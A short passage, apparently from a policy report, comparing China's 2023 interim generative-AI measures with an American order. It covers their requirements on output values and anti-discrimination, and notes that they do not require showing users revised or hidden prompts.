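China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are closer to the American order because they address the values in the output. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and other characteristics, including when they choose training data and design their systems. A company could use a hidden directive to meet either duty. The measures call for greater transparency but do not specifically require services to show users their revised prompts.
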